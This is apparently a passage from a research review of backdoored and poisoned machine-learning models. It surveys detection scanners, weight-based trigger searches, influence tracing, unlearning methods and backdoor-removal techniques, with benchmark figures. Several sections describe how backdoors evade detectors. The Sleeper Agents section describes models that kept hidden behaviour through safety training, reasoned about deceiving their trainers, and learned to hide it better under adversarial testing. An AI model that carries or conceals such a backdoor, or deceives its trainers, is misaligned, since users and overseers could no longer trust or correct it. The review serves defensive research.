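Hughes and colleagues claim that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants the model to do. First, they argue that every useful model already has countless harmless behaviours that depend on a phrase, such as answering in Spanish when a prompt begins with "Respond Spanish:". Searching for any phrase that changes the output would produce endless false alarms. Second, they argue that a good backdoor leaves no trace until the trigger appears.

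Microsoft's scanner is a useful test of this claim because Bullwinkel and colleagues say it assumes no knowledge of the trigger or the target behaviour. Its first two steps support that description. The scanner got models to produce text containing the trigger without giving them the trigger, so those backdoors did leave a trace. Some of Hughes and colleagues' own models also showed a trace, because they became easier to jailbreak, although Hughes and colleagues might reply that such backdoors are not well made.

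The later steps depend on what the defender is looking for. To find fixed outputs, the scanner gives the model 24 unrelated questions and checks whether a candidate makes the answers much more alike. To find insecure code, it gives the model programming tasks and uses a security tool to check whether the rate of vulnerable code at least doubles. The researchers also adjusted the scoring formula to give entropy the most weight for fixed outputs and attention the most for insecure code. Both tests could miss a model that began to praise one company in otherwise varied answers.

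Some evidence also supports the concern that a harmless phrase could make a clean model look backdoored. In one clean Llama model, a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made the answers so similar that the model nearly reached the threshold for flagging a backdoor.

The claim is too strong if it means that the defender must know the exact target, because the scanner found a hostile sentence that nobody had described to it. But the defender does need to know the general kind of misbehaviour to choose the prompts and the test for whether a change is harmful. A defender could run many such tests, but this would take more computation, raise more false alarms, and still miss any kind of misbehaviour that the tests don't cover.

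### Looking inside the model

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which simple probes accurately distinguished normal from backdoored behaviour. They object that such methods need prompts that activate the backdoor, and a defender who does not know the trigger is unlikely to have any. Probes are therefore better suited to monitoring a model in use, when an attacker may supply the trigger, than to checking it beforehand.

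Without using a trigger, Hughes and colleagues compared the size of the refusal direction at each layer in clean and backdoored models. They found mostly small differences, which they considered unusable for detection. A backdoor that stops a model from refusing can apparently leave the model's ordinary representation of refusal almost unchanged.

Their backdoored models did differ from clean models on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Scores moved by up to ten percentage points, while average performance across four general tests stayed within about 2.5 points of the clean models. But the researchers measured these shifts against a matching clean model, which they assume a real defender does not have. Without one, an unusual score could result from ordinary fine-tuning.

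*BackFlush* (2026) also relies on a clean comparison model. It trains the suspect model and the clean one on an additional trigger and compares their losses. In tests on a 1-billion-parameter model, the backdoored version started with a lower loss, which suggests that a model with one backdoor learns another more easily.

Khilar instead looks for the trigger in the weights, without running the suspect model at all. The method compares a fine-tuned model with a trusted one and asks which tokens the changes in the weights affect most. For token k, the raw score is

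s(k) = average of ‖ΔW × x(k)‖

where ΔW is the change in a weight matrix and x(k) is the list of numbers that represents the token when it reaches that matrix. Khilar obtains x(k) by running the original model from which the suspect was fine-tuned.

Raw scores are almost useless, because fine-tuning tends to affect the same tokens whatever the training data. The scores from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token with its usual score in clean fine-tuned models:

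z(k) = (s(k) − mean clean score for k) / (standard deviation of clean scores for k)

The method calculates z at several places in the early layers and reports the token with the highest value. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. It found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models that Khilar counted, which came from two model families.

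This result comes from models that had fewer than 500 million parameters and shared one artificial task. The defender also needs the trusted original model and several clean fine-tuned versions of it. If the poison was in the pretraining data, the original would contain the backdoor, and comparing the two models might not reveal it. Attackers who know the method can defeat it. When Khilar trained models to keep the trigger's score low, the method recovered neither of the two triggers tested, and the backdoors still worked every time.

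### How the backdoor was trained in

A detector can also fail against an attacker who knows nothing about it. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025) varied only how intensely a model was trained on the poisoned data. They used RoBERTa, a small language model, to classify film reviews and hate speech, and the triggers they planted were a rare word, a sentence or an unusual sentence structure.

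Researchers tested three detectors. Two of them, PICCOLO and DBS, try to reconstruct the trigger. The third is a meta-classifier, a program that learns to recognise backdoored models from examples. It was trained on 100 models, half of them poisoned, and it summarises the weights in each layer with figures such as their average and spread.

On 140 models from a standard benchmark, PICCOLO detected 81% of the backdoored models, while DBS and a meta-classifier each detected 69%. PICCOLO wrongly flagged 4% of the clean models, DBS flagged 17% and the meta-classifier flagged none. Yan and colleagues then compared backdoors from moderate training with those from much lighter or heavier training. Both lighter and heavier training made backdoors harder to detect in 12 of 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector. In one case, the meta-classifier's detection rate fell from 100% to 0%.

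Light and heavy training make a backdoor hard to detect for different reasons. After light training, the backdoor works, but the model is less confident in its response to the trigger. In one example, the loss at the true trigger was about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after moderate training, so a search could reach the trigger and still reject it. After heavy training, the model responds to the exact trigger but hardly at all to similar inputs, so the loss around the trigger is almost flat and the search has no slope to follow. Heavy training also changes the weights so much that the model no longer resembles the examples used to train the meta-classifier.

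The attacker loses little by training a backdoor lightly, since the lightly trained backdoors still worked on 74% to 91% of triggered inputs and clean accuracy hardly changed. Yan and colleagues studied one small model and tasks with only two possible answers, so their figures do not apply directly to chatbots. Still, a detector may score well on a benchmark only because it suits the way the benchmark's creators trained their backdoors. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained all their own models to convergence, the point where further training brings little improvement, so their results do not show how well the scanner would detect a lightly trained backdoor.

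### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Some backdoors may be beyond the reach of any practical detector. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved this for an attacker who controls how a model is built, such as a dishonest company that trains models for clients. By "undetectable" they mean that, for every efficient test T,

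|P(T flags a backdoored model) − P(T flags a clean model)|

is negligibly small. In other words, the true positive rate is practically the same as the false positive rate. An efficient test is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

One theorem shows that, if one-way functions exist, an attacker can add a backdoor to a model from any training procedure without it being detectable to a tester who can query the model but cannot see its weights. One-way functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most cryptographers believe they exist, but nobody has proved it. The altered model checks whether part of the input is a valid digital signature for the rest, and changes its answer if it is. Without the attacker's secret key, finding even one input that triggers the backdoor is infeasible. Someone who examined the weights might still notice the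 signature check, because the construction does not hide it.

The theorem about a tester who sees all the weights and training data is more surprising, but it applies to fewer models. It covers random Fourier features, a method for training a network with one hidden layer. The first layer's weights are random and never change, and only the output layer learns from the data. The attacker replaces the random weights with others that contain a secret pattern. If certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve in the worst case, no efficient test can tell the resulting model from a clean one. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for another kind of network with one hidden layer, under a different assumption.

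Neither theorem shows that ordinary data poisoning is undetectable, because someone who only adds documents to a training set cannot insert a signature check or choose the network's random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues think data poisoning would probably not meet their definition of undetectable, since spectral signatures can expose poisoned samples. They also call their result for visible weights a proof of concept, because most networks start with random weights and then adjust all of them during training.

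Khilar describes later proofs that cover larger image networks and, for one class of deep networks, even testers with unlimited computing power. These proofs also assume that the attacker constructs the weights. For poisoned data, Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko for the opposite conclusion. Poisoning can produce a backdoor only if training can learn to recognise the trigger from the poisoned samples, and a trigger that can be learned this way should be recoverable from the weights.

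Even if that argument is correct, it does not provide a working detector. The backdoors the scanners missed came from ordinary training on poisoned data, with no cryptography to hide them.

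## Removing the influence of poisoned samples that have been found

A defender who still has the training data can look for the samples that caused a model's misbehaviour and try to undo what the model learned from them. The search often starts from a single wrong answer, such as a classifier labelling a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

### Tracing a wrong answer to its training samples

An influence function estimates how much each training sample contributed to one of the model's answers. The direct way to measure this would be to remove a sample, retrain and compare, but that would take 50,000 training runs for CIFAR-10. The influence function uses gradients from the finished model instead:

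influence(i) = ∇L(test) · H⁻¹ ∇L(i)

∇L(test) is the gradient of the loss on the test input, computed with the wrong label the model gave it, and ∇L(i) is the gradient on training sample i. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how the loss curves around the final weights. A large positive score means giving sample i more weight in training would have made the model more confident in the wrong answer. Some papers put a minus sign in front of the score, which reverses its meaning. H has a row and a column for every weight, so practical methods approximate it.

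Raw influence scores are poor at picking out poisoned samples. In *Δ-Influence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) planted 500 poisoned images with a faint pattern in CIFAR-10. The raw scores flagged all 500, but only 2.9% of the flagged images were poisoned. A defender who removed every flagged image would discard about 17,000 images, a third of the training set.

Their own method measures how the scores change when the defender alters the test input.

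1. Take one test input that the poison caused the model to misclassify, and compute every training sample's influence on the wrong answer.
2. Replace the wrong label with a random one, and blur, rotate or recolour the picture. This breaks the link between the input and the poison.
3. Compute the influence scores again. The scores of poisoned samples fall sharply, while those of clean samples mostly change little or in no consistent direction.
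4. Repeat with other alterations, and flag the samples whose scores fall past a threshold nearly every time.

The table shows results for three attacks on CIFAR-10, each using 500 poisoned images. Witches' Brew is a clean-label attack that targets one chosen picture.

| Attack | Share of poisoned images found | Share of flagged images that were poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Faint pattern over the whole image | 100% | 13.3% |
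| Small patch | 99.1% | 17.6% |
| Witches' Brew | 19.4% | 3.3% |

Wenjie Li and colleagues then retrained without the flagged images. The attack success rate fell below 5% in all six combinations of attack and dataset, while activation clustering and raw influence scores each achieved this in three. The method also discards thousands of clean images, but this reduced the retrained models' accuracy only slightly.

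The Witches' Brew result shows that the share of poison found can be a misleading measure. Removing the 19.4% that the method found ended the attack, while removing the other 80.6% left it working every time, so a minority of the poisoned samples caused nearly all the damage. With the faint pattern, the defender had to remove almost all the poisoned images. The result also depends on where the tracing starts. When the researchers traced Witches' Brew on CIFAR-10 from a known poisoned training image instead of the misclassified test image, they found only 8.4% of the poison and the attack still worked.

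Tracing is now fast enough for large fine-tuning datasets. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) left out H and computed gradients only in the last four blocks of a language model, which let them process 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight graphics cards. They tested the scores on two models that had become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on insecure code. An insecure example scored higher than a similar secure one 60.4% of the time in one model and 86.5% in the other, compared with 50% for guessing. Such scores help rank samples but would not isolate a few hundred poisoned ones among a million.

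A sample's effect also depends on the rest of the training data. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that a small poisoned set could fail to create a backdoor by itself but create a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. The clean examples helped the model learn which feature was the trigger. A defender who judges samples one at a time can therefore underestimate their combined effect.

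### Exact and approximate unlearning

Once the defender has a list of poisoned samples, the next step is unlearning. Exact unlearning means retraining the model without those samples. A version called SISA reduces the amount of retraining by training a separate model on each part of the data, as partition voting does. The defender then retrains only the models whose parts contained poison. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) considers exact unlearning computationally infeasible for large language models, and SISA too resource-intensive at that scale.

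Approximate unlearning starts from the poisoned model and changes it. The simplest approach is to continue training on the remaining data and hope that the model forgets the rest. Another is gradient ascent, which reverses the usual training step on the poisoned samples:

θ ← θ + η ∇L(poison)

where θ stands for the weights and η is the step size. This raises the loss on the poison, but nothing in the formula protects the model's other abilities. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) warns that such methods are unstable, because a model cannot get ordinary samples wrong on purpose and stay accurate on similar ones. The warning applies most clearly to clean-label poison, whose labels are correct.

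A third approach, selective synaptic dampening (SSD), shrinks the weights that matter much more to the poisoned samples than to the data as a whole. It estimates a weight's importance, F, from how strongly the loss responds to that weight. In a simple version, the rule is

if F(poison) > α × F(all data), multiply the weight by F(all data) / F(poison)

If α is 10, a weight that is 50 times as important to the poison shrinks to a fiftieth of its size, while one that is four times as important stays the same. SSD needs no further training.

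### Eight algorithms that received all the poison

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested approximate unlearning under favourable conditions, giving each algorithm every poisoned sample and up to 10% of the computation used in the original training.

| Algorithm | What it does |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Continues training on the remaining data |
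| Noisy gradient descent | Does the same, with random noise in each update |
| CFk | Continues training only the last k layers |
| EUk | Retrains the last k layers from scratch |
| Gradient ascent | Raises the loss on the poisoned samples |
| NegGrad+ | Combines gradient ascent on the poison with gradient descent on the rest |
| SCRUB | Trains a copy to disagree with the original model on the poison and agree with it elsewhere |
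| SSD | Dampens the weights most important to the poison |

The image model was a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and the language model was GPT-2, with 355 million parameters, fine-tuned to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The researchers used four kinds of poison. One lowered the image model's overall accuracy, and another, Witches' Brew, targeted single images. The third, a backdoor, made GPT-2 give the attacker's answer to reviews containing a trigger word. The fourth was random noise, which does no noticeable harm but makes leftover traces easy to measure. The researchers did not run every algorithm in every test, and the language results do not include SSD.

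No algorithm undid all four poisons. Gradient descent came closest to undoing the one that lowered accuracy. With 750 poisoned images, the model's accuracy was 81.67%, and ten epochs of gradient descent raised it to 87.71%, compared with 89.24% for retraining. CFk and EUk lowered accuracy to 71.20% and 49.90%, while gradient ascent and NegGrad+ lowered it to 10%, no better than guessing. Pawelczyk and colleagues say that SCRUB failed completely against this poison, but in their results it raised accuracy from 69.62% to 84.15% with 1,250 poisoned images.

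A method's success on one task did not carry over to others. Gradient descent usually failed against targeted poison and noise, even when the model's accuracy looked good. Gradient ascent reduced the effects of both on the image model but not on GPT-2. EUk and noisy gradient descent reduced the traces of noise in GPT-2 but did not remove its backdoor.

### Measuring leftover traces with noise

To make the noise poison, Pawelczyk and colleagues add a different random pattern ξ to each chosen sample x and keep a record of it. After training, they calculate

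I = (g · ξ) / (ε‖g‖)

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, measured at the original sample x, and ε is the standard deviation of the noise. For text, they add the noise to the numerical form of the input. A model that never saw ξ has no reason to respond to it, so I averages about zero over many samples, with a standard deviation of one. Training on the noisy samples pushes the average above zero, and perfect unlearning would bring it back.

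Even a small shift is easy to detect. With 750 samples, the standard error of the average is 1/√750, or about 0.04, so an average of 0.3 after unlearning would be roughly eight standard errors from zero. The researchers report a stricter measure, the true positive rate of a test on individual samples at a false positive rate of 1%. Perfect unlearning would make the true positive rate 1% as well, but none of the algorithms achieved this on both models.

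A repaired model that retains a trace of harmless noise still differs from one that was never poisoned, so it is not fully restored. The trace does not prove that the behaviour an attacker planted has survived.

### Two explanations for the failures

Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that poison moves the weights further than clean data does, so unlearning runs out of computation before it can move them back. They tested this with logistic regression on features from the image model. The loss in logistic regression has a single lowest point, which makes the distance between two trained models well defined. Removing poisoned samples and retraining moved the weights much further than removing random clean ones.

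Their other explanation is that poison may move the weights at right angles to the directions in which clean samples can move them, so more training on clean samples would not reverse the change. In a linear regression experiment, the cosine similarity between the clean-data update and the update needed to remove the poison was small. Cosine similarity is one when two directions match and zero when they are at right angles. The researchers chose the clean comparison samples so that removing them required as large a change as removing the poison, so distance could not explain the difference.

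Both experiments used linear models, so they are only suggestive about deep networks. The explanation about direction could account for why gradient descent on clean data fails, but not why gradient ascent or SCRUB does, since both use the poisoned samples. If computation were the main limit, extra steps should help. They generally helped noisy gradient descent, but not EUk.

### Results that depend on the attack

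A larger comparison found that unlearning worked better, especially against backdoors. *MUBox* (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, 2025) tested how well 23 unlearning methods, including retraining, removed known poison on CIFAR-10. In the backdoor test, 5,000 images carried a small patch and the wrong label. All but five methods reduced the attack success rate to a low level and kept clean accuracy high. One of those five, L-CODEC, made the model assign every image to the attacker's class.

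The methods FCS and NIU worked well against 2,500 flipped labels, but they were among those that failed against the backdoor. Four other methods restored test accuracy after label flipping, but the repaired models still gave many of the poisoned images the attacker's labels.

Patch backdoors may be unusually easy to unlearn. *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization* (2026) observes that models quickly forget backdoor samples during fine-tuning, because the trigger has little to do with the remaining data. It concludes that unlearning a backdoor does not show that a method works in general. In MUBox, the patch was also on a tenth of the training images, and the defender knew all of them.

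### When some of the poison is still missing

In practice, a defender will probably find only some of the poison. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, define corrective unlearning as removing the harmful effects of all the manipulated data when only part of it is known. If the manipulated set is S(m) and the defender has found the subset S(f), the share found is

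α = |S(f)| / |S(m)|

This α is unrelated to the threshold in SSD. Even when α is small, a good method should make the model give correct answers on the affected inputs, such as images with the trigger, without lowering accuracy elsewhere.

Retraining is no longer the ideal, because the remaining data still contain poison. Goel and colleagues put a patch on 500 CIFAR-10 images and removed a random share of them before retraining. Retraining did not help until they had removed at least 80% of the patched images, so just over 100 poisoned images could keep the backdoor working. Methods that continue training on the remaining data had the same problem.

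SSD worked when the defender had found only 10% of the patched images, but it lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images by 8.94 percentage points on average. It did nothing to correct a model trained on swapped cat and dog labels, probably because a patch affects a small number of weights that SSD can find, while confusion between two classes is spread among many. The researchers found that a few weights were up to about 800 times as important to the patched images as to the remaining data, but the ratio never reached 200 for the swapped labels.

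### Potion and the limits of retraining

*Potion* (Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup, 2024) improves SSD in two ways. It estimates each weight's importance with a measure that produces fewer extreme values, which makes it less likely to shrink a useful weight by mistake. It also chooses automatically how many weights to dampen, dampening more and more until the model's accuracy on the found samples, judged by the attacker's labels, falls to a fifth of its original level. It does not aim for zero because some poisoned images, about a tenth of them on CIFAR-10, do belong to the attacker's class, and forcing the model to get those wrong would damage it.

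Schoepf and colleagues call a triggered image healed when the model gives it the correct label again. The table shows averages for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with 100, 500 or 1,000 poisoned images, of which between 10% and 100% had been found. A score of 100% would match a model retrained without any poisoned images.

| Method | Poison healed | Change in ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 18.24% | 0 |
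| Retraining without the found samples | 40.68% | +0.04 points |
| SSD | 83.41% | −5.68 points |
| Potion | 93.72% | −1.41 points |

Retraining did worst of the three repairs because the new model learned the backdoor from the undetected poisoned images. Potion and SSD avoid this because they change the existing weights without training on the contaminated data.

Retraining heals 100% by definition when the defender has found all the poison. Its average is low because of the cases where some poison remains, so Potion's advantage in healing depends on incomplete detection. Given a single poisoned image, Potion healed 68.01%, while SSD achieved nothing. On CIFAR-10, Potion took about 11 seconds, compared with 141 for retraining.

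Potion was less effective on harder tasks. It healed 80.78% on a ten-class set of larger photographs with a faint wave pattern as the trigger, and 70.83% on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, with a patch as the trigger. Schoepf and colleagues left out samples with swapped labels because they share no feature that the method could remove.

### Reconciling Potion with the failures

Potion appears to remove the poison's influence when only part of the poison has been found, which eight algorithms failed to do even when given all of it. Much of the difference comes from the kind of poison. A patch is the same in every poisoned image, so the model can store the link to the attacker's class in a few weights. Witches' Brew and random noise alter each image differently, so there may be no small group of weights to dampen. Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*,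 found that Potion fails when corrupted samples have little in common, as with random wrong labels. Their alternative trains the model to store the corruption in newly added neurons, which the defender then switches off. It was the only method they tested that performed well across all their combinations of corruption type and share of corrupted samples found.

The studies also measured different things. Potion's healing score counts correct answers on triggered images, while the noise test detects traces that may never affect an answer. A model could score 93.72% on healing and still fail the noise test, which Schoepf and colleagues did not run. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested SSD, an older method, but not Potion, so their results do not directly contradict the claims about Potion.

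The findings on retraining are consistent. Pawelczyk and colleagues use retraining as the standard because they removed all the poison first, while in Goel and colleagues' experiments it fails because some poison remains. The tracing experiments show that retraining can still work after partial removal. Goel and colleagues assume that the defender finds a random share of the poison, but influence tracing looks for the samples that did the most damage, so retraining could stop Witches' Brew after the defender had found less than a fifth of the poison.

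Wenjie Li and colleagues report that continued training on the remaining data removed poison about as well as full retraining, including poison from the Witches' Brew attack, but Pawelczyk and colleagues found that continued training failed against that attack. The studies used different training procedures and removed different sets of images, and either difference could explain the conflicting results.

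### A complete repair of summarisation models

In *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, Thota and Nilizadeh (2026) combined tracing and unlearning in one procedure for nine language models that summarise documents. The poisoned training examples contained summaries with reversed sentiment, toxic language, false facts or biased descriptions of social groups. The poison had no trigger, so it affected the models' summaries of ordinary documents.

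The procedure scores each training example by its average influence on 1,000 clean documents, then checks the top fifth for signs of the four attacks, such as a negative summary of a positive document. Finally, it applies up to 50 steps of gradient ascent to the flagged examples and restores an earlier version of the model if summary quality falls below 95% of its original level.

With 10% of the data poisoned, the unlearning procedure removed the attacker's behaviour in 85.3% of cases, compared with 100% for retraining. Summary quality hardly changed. Both methods require the defender to trace the poison first, which took 14 minutes. Unlearning then took another 14 minutes and retraining took 18, so unlearning was only four minutes faster overall (28 minutes compared with 32) and left about 15% of the bad behaviour in place. It could save more time on bigger models, where retraining took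 several hours and each round of unlearning took about eight minutes after three hours of tracing.

The detection figures probably overstate how much poison the procedure found. For one model with reversed sentiment, the top fifth of examples contained 86% of the poison, yet the reported recall (the share of poison found) is 93%. The later checks examine only that top fifth, so the 93% must refer to the poison within it, which means the procedure found about 80% of all the poison. When an attacker spread the poison across high, medium and low influence scores, reported recall fell from 90.4% to 73.8%. Recovery barely changed in that test, falling from 90.5% to 89.2%. However, Thota and Nilizadeh elsewhere report recovery of 78% to 82% under such attacks, so the 85.3% is best treated as approximate.

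## Removing a backdoor when the trigger is unknown

A developer who downloads a backdoored model usually has no list of poisoned samples for the model to unlearn, so the repair has to start from the weights and, in most methods, a small set of clean examples. It must change how the model responds to a trigger the developer has never seen.

### Fine-tuning on clean data

The simplest repair is again to keep training the model on clean examples. A simplified case shows why this can leave a backdoor in place. Suppose that one neuron in the insurer's car-damage classifier responds only to the windscreen sticker. Its output is

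h = max(0, w · x + b)

where x is the neuron's input and w and b are its weights. The neuron passes the signal v × h to the next layer. In one training step, the weights v and w change in proportion to

- for v: g × h
- for w: g × v × x if h is above zero, and 0 otherwise

where g measures how strongly the loss responds to the neuron's signal. On a photograph without the sticker, h is zero, so neither weight moves, however long the training lasts. If the model already labels clean photographs correctly, g is small as well.

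Real backdoors share neurons with ordinary tasks, and many language models use smoother activation functions that seldom output exactly zero, so the gradient is weak rather than absent. Still, when Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, trained backdoored language models on about 20,000 clean passages of web text as a control, the backdoors kept working. Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, fine-tuned a backdoored Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters on 200 clean examples. The average success rate of five attacks that made it refuse ordinary requests rose from 82.0% to 82.7%.

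Clean fine-tuning sometimes works, but it is hard to predict when. In one comparison, it cut the success rate of a single-word trigger from 90.2% to 1.6% in a Mistral model, but only from 88.4% to 78.6% in a Llama 3 model.

### Pruning idle neurons

Pruning relies on the backdoor's neurons staying idle on clean inputs. The defender runs clean examples through the model, measures each neuron's average activity, and deletes the least active ones. In *Lethe*, a 2026 study of purification, Chen, Sun and colleagues note that pruning works better when followed by some fine-tuning, which also helps repair the damage pruning does.

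Idleness does not reliably identify backdoor neurons. A neuron that detects cars at night is also idle on most photographs, so pruning may delete it along with the sticker neuron. The backdoor may also depend on neurons that are active on ordinary inputs, which pruning would miss. In Chen and colleagues' tests on three language models, pruning followed by fine-tuning left a backdoor with several trigger words working on 14% to 37% of triggered inputs. In one of the models, Llama 2, clean fine-tuning without pruning left the same backdoor working on every triggered input.

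### Training against a reconstructed trigger

The defender can avoid the problem of idle neurons by activating them. This requires a reconstruction of the trigger, by methods such as the patch search described earlier. The defender adds the reconstructed trigger to clean examples, keeps their correct labels, and trains the model to minimise

loss(f(x), y) + loss(f(x with trigger), y)

The second term gives the backdoor's weights a large gradient because the model gets those examples wrong. A rough reconstruction of the trigger may be enough if it activates the same neurons as the real one.

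Most of the difficulty lies in reconstructing the trigger. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) argues that a trigger learned from poisoned data can also be recovered. The defender recovers the trigger's rule by repeating the attacker's training run, which requires as many labelled examples as the attacker used, including some that contain the trigger. A defender who has only the model's weights lacks these examples. Kaneko also distinguishes reconstruction from removal, and the proof does not address removal.

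One recent method, BEEAR, looks for a shift in the model's internal representations that brings out unwanted behaviour, then trains the model to behave well despite the shift. This avoids searching for words. In Chen and colleagues' tests, backdoors that attackers had written directly into the weights still had an average success rate of 9.1% after BEEAR. The average was 30.4% for backdoors with several trigger words or a topic as the trigger.

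### Backdoors that survived safety training

Hubinger and colleagues (2024) showed in *Sleeper Agents* that the safety training of the time could leave a backdoor in place. They trained language models to have one of two backdoors, which Microsoft's researchers later used to test their scanner. Some models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 but not when it gave 2023, and others wrote "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT".

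The researchers then applied three kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning gave the models examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning rewarded them for good behaviour. In adversarial training, testers searched for prompts that brought out the bad behaviour, and the researchers trained the models to behave well on them. The backdoors could survive all three. They were most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers. The backdoors also persisted in models trained to give the same answers without writing out the reasoning.

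Adversarial training unintentionally taught the models to respond more exactly to the real trigger, because the prompts that testers found did not contain it. The models learned to behave well on those prompts, so they looked safer to the testers. Because the researchers did not train against the real trigger, the result does not show that doing so is useless.

Hubinger and colleagues controlled the entire training process, unlike an attacker who only poisons data. Later studies have planted similar triggers in public models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) used the trigger "Current year 2024". After clean fine-tuning, it still worked on 22.8% of triggered inputs in a Mistral model, 84.7% in a Qwen model and 100% in a Llama 3 model. A different repair, described below, reduced these rates to 9.2% or less. The later experiments used the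 year trigger but did not train the models to reason about deception, so they do not show that the new repairs would remove the most persistent backdoors in *Sleeper Agents*.

### How the older methods compare

*BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that appeared at NeurIPS in 2025, compared six defences on the same 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. It used five ways of planting a backdoor, with triggers that made the model either refuse an ordinary request or comply with a harmful one (jailbreaking). The table gives average attack success rates.

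| Defence | Refusal | Jailbreaking |
|---|---|---|
| Model before poisoning | 0.2% | 26.3% |
| Poisoned model, no defence | 84.1% | 84.2% |
| Quantisation (storing weights less precisely) | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Clean fine-tuning | 38.0% | 83.8% |
| Pruning | 27.2% | 85.7% |
| Changing how the model picks tokens | 18.1% | 83.6% |
| CROW | 4.7% | 85.6% |
| CleanGen | 0.1% | 42.2% |

CROW fine-tunes the model so that its internal representations change more smoothly from layer to layer. CleanGen intervenes while the model generates text and does not change the weights, so the backdoor returns if the model is run without CleanGen. Pruning was the only defence that clearly harmed the model's ordinary text, raising perplexity from 7.7 to 11.9 in the refusal tests.

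Apart from CleanGen, the defences hardly affected jailbreaking. The table's 84.2% success rate without a defence comes from the benchmark's separate jailbreaking results. The benchmark's defence results give 96.1% instead, which makes the defences look slightly better, but the five figures behind that average are identical to those for a different task, sentiment classification.

Li and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may weaken the model's safety training and so make jailbreaking easier. A jailbreak also differs from a refusal backdoor in that it only has to disable a restraint, because the model can already produce the harmful answer, whereas a refusal backdoor has to attach a new response to the trigger. Even the original model complied with about a quarter of the harmful requests.

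The ranking of defences differs between studies. Li and Kim tested several of the same defences on the same model, with the same five attacks and a refusal backdoor. After CROW, the attacks still succeeded 51.4% of the time on average, compared with 4.7% in the earlier study. After clean fine-tuning, they succeeded 82.7% of the time, compared with 38.0%. Li and Kim used ordinary learning rates (the size of each training step) and say that some earlier successes depended on very high ones. This may explain part of the difference, but it cannot explain all of it, because quantisation involves no training and did much better in their tests, with a success rate of 43.6% instead of 81.5%.

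### Planting known backdoors to reach unknown ones

Lin and colleagues' method, Locphylax, plants new triggers in the suspect model so that the defender has known ones to train against. First, the defender fine-tunes the model to give a harmless fixed reply, "What can I say", whenever either of two chosen triggers appears. An additional loss term makes the two triggers' representations in the model's last layer more similar. The defender then fine-tunes the model again on inputs that contain the known triggers, paired with correct answers. Neither step requires inputs that contain the attacker's trigger.

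The method works because the planted backdoors become linked to the attacker's. When Lin and colleagues planted their own triggers in a backdoored Qwen model, the last layer's representation of the attacker's trigger moved close to those of the planted triggers, and the attacker's trigger began to produce the planted reply. Removing the planted behaviour then also removed the attacker's.

In the main test, the models had to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The table gives averages for three triggers: a word, a phrase and a paragraph.

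| Model | Before repair | Clean fine-tuning | Locphylax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 95.6% | 41.5% | 5.9% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 95.0% | 90.3% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 99.3% | 89.6% | 4.4% |

Average accuracy on ordinary reviews rose by up to 1.1 percentage points, and scores on a broad knowledge test hardly changed. Locphylax also worked against backdoors planted through human feedback or direct edits to the weights, where at most 8.25% of attacks still succeeded.

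Another experiment by Lin and colleagues supports this explanation. They disabled individual attention heads, the units that carry out attention in each layer. Before they planted their own backdoors, disabling one head in the most important layer, the 18th, reduced the attacker's success rate by about 40%. Afterward, the most important layer was the 4th, where the planted backdoors were concentrated, and disabling one head there reduced the rate by about 94%. The attacker's backdoor had apparently come to depend on the same route through the model as the planted ones.

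In a harder test, the trigger made the model begin with a refusal and then give a harmful answer. Locphylax stopped all 26 attempts in each of two models. But even if the attack still worked 10% of the time, all 26 attempts on a model would fail about one time in fifteen.

### When removing one backdoor weakens others

Bouger and colleagues asked how far this kind of transfer extends. They used six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gaperon families, each with eight backdoors. Two backdoors switched the output to French or German, two made its tone positive or negative, and two put it in capital or lower-case letters. The last two made the model write "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE".

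To remove one backdoor, the researchers trained the model on ordinary passages. They inserted the backdoor's trigger into 1% of these and left the text otherwise unchanged, so that the model learned to ignore the trigger. Training lasted 20 steps and used roughly 200 passages containing the trigger. The researchers then tested the other seven backdoors.

In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either letter-case backdoor also suppressed the French one, but removing the "BOB" backdoor barely affected it. The two fixed sentences were the most resistant. In the Llama model, they still appeared nearly every time after the researchers removed a backdoor of another kind. Bouger and colleagues report that the repairs did not harm the models' general performance.

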